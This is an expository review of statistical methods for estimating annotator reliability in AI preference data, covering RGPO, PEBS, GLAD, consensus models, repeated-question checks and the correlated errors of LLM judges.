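Huang and colleagues used helpfulness votes from two public datasets, MultiPref and a part of HelpSteer2 that records disagreements. They trained two small language models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with three existing methods, each with and without RGPO. One of these methods, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), adjusts the language model directly on the chosen and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. The table shows win rates for Llama trained with DPO on MultiPref. In both benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, an AI judge compares the model's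 responses with those of an older GPT-4 model. The AlpacaEval figures are corrected for response length.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 30.3% | 36.9% |
| DPO, all annotators equal | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| DPO, least confident comparisons removed | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| RGPO without reliability estimation | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| RGPO without consistency weights | 37.5% | 45.4% |
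| Full RGPO | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Across both datasets, both models, three training methods and three scores, RGPO improved 32 of 36 results, 15 of them significantly. The largest gains came with SimPO, a training method that was unstable on HelpSteer2. On that dataset, SimPO without RGPO cut Llama's uncorrected AlpacaEval win rate from 31.6% to 12.3%. With RGPO, the win rate was 25.6%, still lower than before training.

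Most of the benefit for Llama comes from the reliability estimates, but those estimates also change which comparisons remain in the training data. On MultiPref, the share labelled as ties rose from 12% to 29%, so RGPO trained on 7,424 comparisons instead of 9,177. Discarding contested comparisons may help by itself, regardless of who cast the votes. The test that removed low-confidence comparisons used annotators' stated confidence rather than how closely their votes split. A fairer control would remove the same number of comparisons, choosing those with the closest votes, but Huang and colleagues don't report one.

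RGPO has no parameter for item difficulty, and its reliability scores only partly account for it. The tie label can absorb some ambiguous comparisons, but among those labelled as having a better response, the model treats all comparisons with the same true label as equally hard. RGPO will therefore underrate an annotator whose batch contains mostly close calls, although Huang and colleagues say that its scores account for difficulty and so don't unfairly penalize annotators who get many ambiguous comparisons.

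The scores are also unstable for people who cast few votes. On MultiPref, most annotators scored between 0.5 and 0.8, but some scored below 0.4, and Huang and colleagues found that most of these low scorers had labelled very few comparisons. An estimate based on so few votes should stay close to the group average.

### Pulling individual estimates towards the group

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applies this idea to people who score responses from 0 to 100. Some people give high scores to everything, and some use only a small part of the scale. PEBS takes a reward model trained on everyone's preferences and fits a line that converts its output into each person's scores:

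$$\text{score} = u_i\,r + v_i + \text{noise}$$

The slope $u_i$ is how strongly person $i$'s scores respond to the reward, and the offset $v_i$ is how generous they are overall. PEBS then pulls each estimate towards the group's average. For the slope,

$$\hat u_i^{\text{shrunk}} = \omega_i\hat u_i + (1 - \omega_i)\bar u, \qquad \omega_i = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_i}$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of true slopes between people and $V_i$ is the uncertainty in this person's estimate. If $V_i$ is a quarter of $\tau^2$, the person's own estimate gets 80% of the weight. If it is four times $\tau^2$, it gets 20%.

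Raj tested PEBS on 1,394 participants in PRISM, a dataset of conversations between people and AI systems. The error is the root mean squared difference between predicted and actual scores on held-out responses.

| Correction to the reward model | Error, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 27.13 |
| One line for everybody | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each person | 23.73 |
| Separate lines, pulled towards the average | 23.33 |

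PEBS reduced the error by 8.6% compared with a single line, but separate lines without shrinkage had already reduced it by 7.0%. Shrinkage matters more for people with few ratings. PEBS did better than the single line once it had five ratings from a person, whereas the unshrunk lines needed 20 to match the single line. With about three ratings, PEBS did worse.

Most of the gain comes from the offsets. Correcting only the offset reduced the error by 7.5%, and correcting only the slope by 0.7%. But the offset cancels when the same person compares two responses:

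$$(u_i r_A + v_i) - (u_i r_B + v_i) = u_i(r_A - r_B)$$

Only the slope remains, in the same position as $\gamma_i$ in the multiplier model. The slope isn't quite a measure of reliability, because reliability also depends on how erratic a person's scores are, and PEBS assumes the same amount of noise for everyone. PEBS therefore mainly estimates how people use the rating scale. It has no parameter for item difficulty, although the reward gap between two responses implicitly plays that role.

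PEBS also can't improve a reward model's choice between two responses, because a line with a positive slope never changes their order. The reward model agreed with 68.34% of people's preferences with either the single line or PEBS. The corrected gaps fit the choices better, reducing the average Bradley–Terry training loss by 5.7%. But the median change was close to zero, so the improvement came from a minority of people. On MultiPref, where annotators give ordered preferences instead of scores out of 100, PEBS reduced the error by only 0.5%.

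Raj reports a larger effect from relabelling the PRISM comparisons with the corrected rewards and training new language models on them. Accuracy on people left out of training rose by 8.8 percentage points for one model and 12.9 for another. Since the correction almost never changes which response scores higher, much of this gain may come from replacing individual votes with the reward model's rankings rather than from what PEBS estimated about each person.

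### What preference datasets record

These methods require a record of who cast each vote, and Dawid–Skene and GLAD also require several votes on the same comparison. Huang and colleagues say that very few public preference datasets have multiple votes per comparison and that many omit annotator identities. Each of the three datasets in these studies has at least one of the two.

| Dataset | Comparisons used | Annotators | Votes per comparison | Annotator identities |
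|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 26,876 | 1,391 | One | Yes |
| MultiPref | 10,461 | 227 | Several | Yes |
| HelpSteer2, disagreement data | 11,824 | Not identified | Up to six | No |

PRISM participants rated responses in their own conversations, so different participants judged different pairs. A participant whose choices often contradict the reward model may be careless, may have unusual tastes, or may have asked about subjects that the reward model judges poorly. Whether unusual tastes should count as unreliability depends on whether the comparison has a true answer.

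HelpSteer2 records don't identify annotators across comparisons, so Huang and colleagues treated all the first-listed votes as one annotator, all the second-listed votes as another, and so on. They argue that these positions are informative because their reliability scores range from 0.48 to 0.70 and their scoring patterns differ. But each position may combine votes from many people, and the differences could also come from the comparisons. If a project collects extra votes only when the first few disagree, the later positions will contain mostly hard comparisons, and a model that doesn't account for difficulty will underestimate their reliability.

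### Why GLAD learns nothing from single votes

With one vote per comparison, GLAD can't estimate anything. If both labels are equally likely beforehand, the probability of annotator $i$'s vote on item $j$ is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(\alpha_i\beta_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - \sigma(\alpha_i\beta_j)\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Ability and difficulty both drop out of the likelihood, so every possible set of values fits the votes equally well and the estimates reproduce the priors, even with a million comparisons. If one label is more common, a vote for the rarer one is slight evidence that the annotator is weak or the item is hard, but it can't show which.

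When two annotators judge the same comparisons, we can measure how often they agree, but, as in cultural consensus theory, that rate alone can't determine how accurate each of them is. If they agree on 68% of comparisons, both could be right 80% of the time, or one could always be right and the other right 68% of the time. Adding a third annotator who shares comparisons with both resolves this ambiguity, although the difficulty of each comparison remains poorly determined.

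A reward model can be trained on one vote per comparison because it doesn't need a separate difficulty for each comparison. Chen and colleagues showed this in a simulation with 100 objects, 100 annotators of mixed quality and a fixed total of 4,000 votes.

| How the votes were spread | Ranking accuracy, Bradley–Terry | Ranking accuracy, Crowd-BT | Correlation of estimated and true annotator quality |
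|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 pairs, one vote each | 0.849 | 0.946 | 0.950 |
| 400 pairs, ten votes each | 0.804 | 0.894 | 0.950 |
| 200 pairs, 20 votes each | 0.748 | 0.803 | 0.970 |

Single votes gave the best ranking and still identified the good annotators, because each object appeared in about 80 pairs. A vote for A over B could be checked against everyone else's votes on A and on B. However, the simulated annotators were equally accurate on close and lopsided pairs, so the simulation did not test how well difficulty can be estimated.

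Language data often lack this kind of repetition. If a project generates two new responses for every prompt, each response appears in only one comparison, and only the reward model's ability to generalize from one text to another connects the comparisons. Estimates of annotator reliability then depend on the reward model being right, and there are no repeated votes to check it against.

A little deliberate overlap would provide that check. Suppose 100 annotators cast 400 votes each. If they all judge the same 40 comparisons and each judges another 360 that nobody else sees, the project covers 36,040 comparisons, about 90% of what it would cover with no overlap. Each shared comparison gets 100 votes, enough to estimate its difficulty well. If those votes also settle the labels, the accuracy estimate for an annotator who is right 75% of the time has a standard error of about seven percentage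 points. Spreading the same 4,000 shared votes over 400 comparisons, with ten votes each, would cover a wider range of prompts but give a less precise estimate of each comparison's difficulty.

The shared comparisons should be a random sample that includes close calls, since obvious ones reveal little about judgement. The project should assign the remaining comparisons at random, so that experts don't look worse because they were given all the hard prompts. The dataset also needs a stable pseudonym for each annotator, or nobody else can use the overlap.

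A project could also choose the overlap as it goes. Chen and colleagues' adaptive method picks each new pair and annotator together, and sometimes tests an annotator with a pair whose answer is already fairly clear. On the reading-level data, reaching 98% of the best accuracy took 1,400 votes with a moderate amount of testing, 1,850 when the method gave no extra credit for testing annotators, 3,650 with too much testing, and 7,250 with random assignment.

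## When disagreement between annotators is not error

GLAD assumes that every item has one true label, so if two annotators vote differently, one of them must be wrong. This assumption is reasonable for Greebles, whose sex the software fixed in advance, but less so for many judgements about AI responses. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) gives the example of liberal and conservative raters who consistently apply different standards when judging the tone of political content.

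### Seven annotators against three

Suppose ten annotators judge the same 20 pairs of responses, and nobody misreads anything or clicks carelessly. Each pair has a blunt response and a gentle one that are otherwise equally good, and the blunt one comes first in half the pairs. Seven annotators value directness and always choose the blunt response, while the other three value tact and always choose the gentle one.

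With its usual priors, GLAD estimates an ability of 1.34 for the seven annotators and −0.91 for the three. If every ability and every $\log\beta$ starts at 1, the first E-step gives the blunt response a 99.998% probability of being the correct label in each pair. The three annotators then seem to be wrong 20 times out of 20, so their estimated ability turns negative and GLAD reverses their votes. By the end, the estimated chance that the blunt response is the wrong label is less than one in a billion billion.

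GLAD also rates these pairs as easy. Their $\beta$ is 4.1, compared with about 2.7 for a pair with no votes, because the negative abilities explain all of the disagreement. The fitted model gives every vote a probability of at least 97%, so checks of fit would show little wrong. We could not tell from these votes whether the three annotators with negative abilities have the opposite taste or are lying.

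The result is less extreme if the annotators also judge 80 factual comparisons and all give the same answers. GLAD then estimates an ability of about 2.3 for the seven and 0.7 for the three. The three now score above zero but far below the seven, even though they made no factual mistakes. GLAD still assigns a probability close to 1 to its labels on the 20 contested pairs.

In the impact statement of their paper on item response models, Wullschleger and colleagues warn that ability estimates could be biased for annotators with "valid, but non-majority views".

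The bias also affects what a reward model learns. A Bradley–Terry model trained on the ten separate votes would estimate a reward gap of 0.85, the gap at which 70% of people choose the blunt response. If it were trained on GLAD's labels instead, the blunt response would win every time, and the estimated gap would keep growing until something else in the training stopped it.

### Asking the same person twice

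Asking annotators some questions twice can help separate dissent from carelessness. The table shows what to expect for two-way comparisons, assuming that the majority's label counts as correct and that an annotator's mistakes on the two occasions are independent.

| Annotator | Agreement with the majority | Agreement with their own earlier votes |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% |
| Right 75% of the time | 75% | 62.5% |
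| Consistently holds the opposite value | 0% | 100% |
| Consistently lies | 0% | 100% |

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that projects should run checks like this before deciding how to combine votes. They draw on decades of survey research. In 1964, for example, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers, which suggested that many had no opinion to report.

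Ghafouri and colleagues place responses on a spectrum from non-attitudes, which carry no information about a person's values, to genuine preferences. To illustrate this, they searched PRISM for cases where one person gave the same response, from the same model to the same prompt, scores that differed by at least 15 points. They found 44 and classified them by hand.

| Type of response | Example | Cases | Suggested treatment |
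|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no preference behind the score | A standard reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: a judgement formed on the spot | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact: a failure of the task | A response that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
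| Genuine but unsettled preference | An AI's agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | 1 | Use it for training and allow for different views |

These counts don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the sample contains only inconsistent scores. The classification is also partly circular. All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, were classified as non-attitudes, but the coders had used the type of content to judge whether a real preference was plausible. A score may also depend on what else the person had just read.

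Ghafouri and colleagues propose four diagnostics:

- Temporal consistency is whether a person gives the same answer to the same item later.
- Framing consistency is whether they give the same answer when only the wording changes.
- Order consistency is whether they still prefer the same response when the two swap places.
- Cross-item consistency is whether their answers to different items about the same value fit together.

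Ghafouri and colleagues tested framing consistency on data from *PluriHarms* (2026), a benchmark in which US annotators rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. One hundred annotators had rated seven pairs of similar prompts, giving 673 pairs of scores. The two scores differed by at least 15 points, the study's threshold for inconsistency, in 240 of these pairs (36%).

That figure is too high, because they judged that four of the seven pairs should receive different scores. In one, the second prompt asked for a more graphic account of cruelty to a cat. In their detailed results, about 106 differences of more than 15 points were in the direction they thought correct. The three pairs they considered equivalent give a better measure. On those, 16.7% of annotators gave scores more than 30 points apart. One annotator scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems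 at 100 in one wording and 0 in the other. But annotators as a group also scored the second wording 15 points lower, so they may have seen a real difference.

### What the harm ratings show

The study's most striking claim concerns what happens when a project removes inconsistent annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and computed an inconsistency ratio for each annotator $i$ and theme $t$:

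$$\text{inconsistency}_{i,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } i\text{'s ratings within theme } t}{\text{expected variance of a random set of } i\text{'s ratings}}$$

A ratio near 1 means the annotator's ratings vary about as much within the theme as across randomly chosen prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average, and more inconsistent annotators tended to give lower mean harm ratings (correlation −0.65). According to the abstract, filtering out the inconsistent annotators shifts mean ratings by over 13 points and flips the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts.

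The detailed results suggest smaller effects. The 13 points are the gap between the two halves, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about 6.6 points. To classify each prompt, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote on whether it scored above 50. Compared with draws from all annotators, 17 prompts changed classification when they drew only from the more consistent half, and 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% figure would match the 17 changes if there were about 91 prompts, or all 28 changes if there were about 150. In the second case, removing the less consistent half would change the classification of only about 11% of prompts.

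More seriously, the ratio doesn't measure whether people contradict themselves. Suppose one annotator scores five privacy prompts at 90 each, while another scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 and would give the same scores next month. If their ratings vary equally overall, the second has a much higher ratio, although they may just be drawing finer distinctions. People who think some prompts on an alarming theme are harmless will tend to have both a higher ratio and a lower mean rating. This could explain why "inconsistent" annotators seem more permissive, and a filter based on the ratio might remove some of the most careful judges. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting would produce a better reward model.

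Even true self-contradiction has several possible causes. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) describes two annotators who scored 250 texts a second time. Their new scores correlated at 0.68 with each other, but only at 0.58 and 0.42 with their own earlier scores. Random changes wouldn't have produced such close agreement, so the two may have come to understand the task more similarly. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026), one person labelled the same material three times, months apart. The changes followed a pattern over time, as they might if the person's standards had drifted, instead of clustering on a few hard passages. Repeating questions within one session would not detect such drift.

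Self-consistency is therefore better than agreement with others for telling a dissenter from someone who clicks at random, but it is a poor measure of reliability by itself. It can't detect someone who consistently lies or always picks the longer response. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that it also misses people who read the question differently. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both may be consistent while answering different questions. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest using interviews or statistical comparisons between groups to find such cases.

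Repeats are cheap. In Ghafouri and colleagues' example, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. With 20, the self-agreement rate of someone who is right 75% of the time has a standard error of about 11 points. The check therefore can't reliably separate that person from a random clicker, but it would usually distinguish either from a consistent dissenter.

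The way disagreement changes over a project can also help distinguish ambiguity from error. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) found that annotators of political texts in Setswana, a southern African language, confused "negative" with "neutral" throughout the project, which fits the indirect way speakers express criticism. In later batches, disagreement rose across every pair of labels, which the study attributes to problems such as labelling without paying attention.

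### What the annotators are there to do

Whether dissent should lower an annotator's score also depends on why the project asked for their judgment. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. In the extension model, annotators answer as the system's designers would. In the evidence model, they provide information about a fact or about the community's preferences. In the authority model, they help decide how the system should behave because they represent the public, and designers have reason to follow the annotators' decision even when they would have chosen differently.

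An ability score makes sense in some of these roles but not in others, as the 7–3 vote shows.

| Role | What a 7–3 vote means | Does an ability score make sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Some annotators depart from the designers' view | Yes, if the designers' own labels are the standard |
| Evidence about a fact | Some annotators are wrong | Yes |
| Evidence about community preferences | Roughly 70% of people prefer the blunt response | Only if annotators are predicting what others think |
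| Authority | The blunt response wins by seven votes to three | No |

OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, is Coyne's main example of extension. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and an agreement rate below 75% with their labels counted against applicants for annotation work. GLAD can't make that comparison without gold labels from the designers. If the designers preferred gentle responses, GLAD would rank the ten annotators in exactly the wrong order.

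GLAD's assumption that each item has one true label holds for questions of fact, such as whether a medication dosage is correct, but fails when the question is what a community prefers. If the ten annotators are a random sample of the community, the best estimate is that 70% of people in it prefer the blunt response, with a standard error of about 14 points. GLAD's answer of almost 100% is the probability that a label is correct, and reading it as the share of people who prefer the blunt response would greatly overstate that share.

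Under the authority model, annotators count because of whom they represent, so weighting them by agreement defeats the purpose. Coyne uses "self-defeat" for features that work against a project's aim, such as removing people who disagree with the designers when the aim is to reflect community standards. GLAD would count the three dissenters' votes for the other side, which goes further than removing them. A project could still repeat some questions to check that votes record what people think, but excluding everyone who answers inconsistently would change who is represented.

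Projects often leave annotators' role unclear. Coyne notes that InstructGPT's annotators had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", a requirement that leaves open whether they should apply company policy, community standards or their own judgement. Coyne recommends collecting and combining judgements separately for different qualities, although designers must then decide how much each quality counts. With a single ability score, the three dissenters' taste in tone would reduce their weight on the 80 factual comparisons above. Separate scores for each quality would prevent this.

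### Testing for more than one answer key

The objection to a single true label is weak for many feedback tasks. Code either passes a correct set of tests or fails it, and annotators who misjudge a factual claim have made a mistake whatever their values. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) advises researchers to work out how much a task depends on personal beliefs before choosing how to handle disagreement.

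The votes can also provide evidence of separate answer keys. Cultural consensus theory originally assumed one key for everyone, but in 2012 Royce Anders and Batchelder extended its yes-or-no model to groups with different keys. Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014), in *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses*, did the same for answers on a continuous scale. In their model, the correlation between the answers of two people $i$ and $m$ is

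$$r_{im} = r_i\, r_m\, r_{\text{keys}}$$

where $r_i$ and $r_m$ are the correlations between each person's answers and their own group's key, and $r_{\text{keys}}$ is the correlation between the two keys. If everyone shares a key, $r_{\text{keys}}$ is 1, which produces the single large factor that Romney and colleagues checked for. Additional keys usually produce additional large factors.

The test can miss a second key. When two keys are exact opposites, as in the blunt and gentle example, $r_{\text{keys}}$ is −1 and there is still only one factor. Its values are positive for one group and negative for the other, which shows a conflict, but liars could produce the same pattern. Anders and colleagues note that the test can also miss keys that are very similar or groups that are small. With the 80 factual comparisons added, the two keys match on 80% of items and have a correlation of 0.6.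 All ten people then have positive values on the first factor, which is about five times as large as the second. That ratio is close to the one for the 41 students in Romney and colleagues' test, who did share a key, so an analyst could easily overlook the second group.

With enough data, these models can recover the separate keys. Anders and colleagues simulated three groups of 20 people who each answered 30 questions, then fitted models with one to four groups. The three-group model was the smallest that reproduced the pattern of factors, and it assigned all 60 people to the correct group. Other simulations succeeded with groups as small as six people. But everyone in these simulations answered every question, whereas online annotators often have few items in common. Three dissenters would also be a smaller group than any in those tests.

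Information about the annotators can make the task easier. *NUTMEG* (2025) extends item response models by using annotators' backgrounds to infer a separate label for each subpopulation. In simulations, it recovered each group's labels and still identified spammers, even with few votes per group. The method depends on recording the traits that divide annotators. If taste in tone is unrelated to age, politics or any other recorded trait, the three annotators who prefer gentle responses will be scattered across the groups and will still look unreliable.

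Another option is to predict each person's views. *PluriHarms* found that personalized predictions of harm ratings were significantly more accurate than predictions based on consensus. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2023) describes groups that disagree as having multiple "ground truths". A model with several answer keys can estimate what each group prefers, but if a system gives everyone the same response, its designers or the public must still decide which preferences it should follow.

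## AI models as raters

Large language models (LLMs) now supply many of the votes that projects once bought from people. Researchers call a model used this way an LLM judge. GLAD can treat the judge as one more annotator, as Whitehill and colleagues proposed for automatic classifiers. A judge can label every item in a project, which gives plenty of votes for estimating its ability.

The weak point is conditional independence, because models that share training data may also share mistakes.

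### Three copies of one judge

Suppose five raters label each item by majority vote. Three are copies of an LLM judge that is right 70% of the time, and the copies always vote alike. The other two are people who are each right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent of each other and of the judge's. Every item has one of two equally common labels. The three copies form the majority on every item, so majority vote is right 70% of the time.

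GLAD makes the same mistakes. If every ability and every $\beta$ starts at 1, the copies seem to be right on 92% of items after the first E-step and each person on 68%. The M-step then raises the copies' abilities and lowers the people's, which makes the copies' labels look even more probable. By the time the fit settles, the copies look almost perfect. Each person seems to be right only when they agree with the copies, which happens when both are right or both are wrong:

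$$0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.62$$

The model therefore ranks the two people last, although they are the best annotators, and its labels are 70% accurate, worse than either person's. Both people disagree with the copies on 22% of items, and the copies are wrong on 87% of those. GLAD would rate these items as harder but keep the copies' labels.

Checking how often pairs of annotators agree would reveal a problem. The two people agree on 68% of items. If each were independently right 62% of the time, they would agree on about 53%, and in GLAD no mix of easy and hard items could raise their agreement above 62%. If the analyst then counted the copies as one annotator, the agreement rates would give the correct accuracies of 80%, 80% and 70%, and a majority vote among the three would be right 86% of the time.

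Exact copies are easy to spot. It is harder to notice when models from different companies fail on the same items.

### How far models' errors coincide

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models answering four-option questions, the average was 60%. Choosing among the wrong options at random would give 33%, and GLAD's version for several labels implies the same rate. Among 349 models answering another set of questions, most with ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

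Some of this overlap would occur without shared training, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. But overlap was greater between models from the same company, and between models that were both accurate, even when they came from different companies. One pair, from Google and Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

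When models make the same mistakes, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

With only two labels, any two wrong votes match, so researchers look at whether judges err on the same items. The correlation between two judges' errors is 1 if they always err together and 0 if their errors are unrelated. If the average correlation among $n$ judges is $\bar\rho$, the effective number of judges is

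$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine judges from seven model families, using four datasets. Three of the datasets test reasoning about short texts, and 100 people labelled each item in them. The fourth, RewardBench, contains pairs of AI responses in which one is known to be better.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
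|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of judges | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Majority vote expected with independent errors | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The best single judge matched or beat the panel on all four, although a project needs gold labels to identify that judge. On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Even random guessing by all nine among the three labels would have produced only about 26 such items.

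Some of these errors may reflect judges applying a different standard than most people do. The gold labels on the three text datasets are the majority view of 100 people, and many of the items are ambiguous. On MNLI, about half of the unanimous errors came from judges seeing a contradiction where most people didn't. Human votes aren't fully independent either. Kohli estimates that ten human votes on these datasets are worth between four and six independent ones.

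More accurate judges don't necessarily make more independent errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench 2, a newer benchmark. The three were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, making them equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. At these rates, when one is wrong, each of the others is wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent. The errors of ten judges built from five smaller open-weight models had a correlation of about 0.2, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

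Models' errors are also correlated in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models' errors on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77. The study cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people from earlier research, so the comparison is loose.

### Modelling the dependence

Better aggregation can help with correlated judges if the panel includes independent annotators whom the others are outvoting. In the copied-judge example, the five annotators have an average error correlation of 0.3 and an effective number of 2.3, yet counting the copies once raises accuracy from 70% to 86%. Kohli's conclusion that better aggregation can't make up for correlated judges is therefore too strong. Kohli argues that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote from about 2.2, but Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority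 vote.

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, describe a way to do this without gold labels. An Ising model, borrowed from the physics of magnets, gives each pair of judges its own link. For a two-label item with true label $z$, the probability of the votes $L_1, \dots, L_n$ is

$$P(L_1, \dots, L_n \mid z) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i h_i^{(z)} L_i + \sum_{i<m} W_{im}^{(z)} L_i L_m\Big)$$

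The number $h_i^{(z)}$ sets how readily judge $i$ votes 1 when the true label is $z$. A positive $W_{im}^{(z)}$ means that judges $i$ and $m$ tend to vote 1 together more often than the label explains, so the model can give their agreement less weight. If every $W$ is zero, the model reduces to the two-class Dawid–Skene model.

How often judges agree can itself be evidence of the true label. Suppose every judge votes 1 half the time whatever the true label is, but the judges agree much more often when the label is 1. No single vote gives any information about the label, so a weighted vote doesn't either. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that their model's error rate in such a case approaches zero as the number of judges grows.

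They tested six judges on three tasks: whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic, and whether a summary is correct.

| Method | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Weighted vote that assumes independence | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Ising model, same links for both labels | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Ising model, separate links for each label | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.68 |

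These gains are large for a method that uses only votes, but the main comparison leaves out the best single judge, which beat the panel in most of Kohli's tests. The model also needs a reasonably large panel. With four judges, the version with separate links has 21 unknowns, but the votes provide only 15 independent numbers to estimate them from. With five judges, both counts are 31.

Hossain and colleagues had less success with a method that discounts agreement between judges whose errors are correlated. It didn't consistently beat simple vote counts, perhaps because it only chose which majority labels to keep and never changed any. They recommend using about 100 trusted labels to choose a voting method. Checking the copied judge against that many labels would also put its accuracy at around 70%, give or take five points, instead of nearly perfect. Albert and Dodd's objection still applies,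 since votes alone may not show which form of dependence is right.

### Testing a judge with different prompts

Item response models can also help to diagnose a single judge. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, published such a method in February. They gave each of seven judges four versions of the same prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with some words replaced by synonyms. Each version plays the part of an annotator, and the items are the summaries, chat replies or images that the judge scores. The graded response model, an extension of the 2PL model to ordered scores, gives the probability that version $i$ awards item $j$ a score of at least $k$:

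$$P(L_{ij} \geq k) = \sigma\big(a_i(q_j - t_{ik})\big)$$

Here $q_j$ is the item's quality, which takes the place of the true label, $a_i$ is the version's discrimination, and $t_{ik}$ is the quality at which the version has an even chance of awarding $k$ or more.

The first phase needs no human labels. For each version, Choi and colleagues measured how much estimated quality varied among items with the same score. They called a judge consistent if the standard deviation of this figure across versions was less than 10% of its mean. They also computed marginal reliability, where $V_j$ is the uncertainty in the quality estimate for item $j$:

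$$\frac{\text{variance of } \hat q_j}{\text{variance of } \hat q_j + \text{average } V_j}$$

They treated a value above 0.7 as acceptable. No judge passed both tests on every criterion. GPT-4o passed both tests on three of the four summary criteria but was sensitive to wording on the fourth, coherence. For chat replies, more detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4o's naturalness scores much more consistent, but step-by-step reasoning made the smaller GPT-4o-mini less consistent on all five criteria.

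The second phase compares the judges' scores with people's. The correlations were roughly 0.2 to 0.5 on text and close to zero on images, even though marginal reliability on images was between 0.80 and 0.96. The copied-judge example suggests how scores can be reliable without matching people's. The four versions all use the same model, so a mistake that they all repeat looks like real quality. The first phase can therefore identify erratic judges, but it can't show that a consistent judge is right.

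### A coefficient that describes the responses

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, showed in September that a reliability figure may say little about the judge at all. The main example is KR-20, a classical coefficient for tests marked right or wrong. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-element checklists. The judge is the only annotator, and each item is an answer paired with one checklist element, which the answer either includes or doesn't. For $K$ elements, the coefficient is

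$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)}{s^2}\right)$$

where $p_k$ is the share of answers credited with element $k$ and $s^2$ is the variance of the total scores. It is high when some answers contain most of the elements and others contain few. Nothing in the formula refers to the judge's accuracy.

KR-20 needs no human labels, but Zhu's demonstration needed gold labels, which were available because Zhu had built each answer from a known set of elements. On the 180 answers with usable verdicts, the judge misjudged 4.72% of the elements, yet KR-20 was almost the same for its verdicts (0.522) as for the gold labels (0.523). This match was partly a coincidence. Randomly scattered errors would have lowered KR-20 to 0.470, but the judge's errors clustered within certain answers, which raised it again.

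Zhu then simulated judges with the same error rate and changed only the answers. KR-20 was 0.01 when all the answers had the same expected number of elements and 0.68 when that number varied widely. The real test used only one judge and 13 questions, but the argument follows from the formula and doesn't depend on the size of the test.

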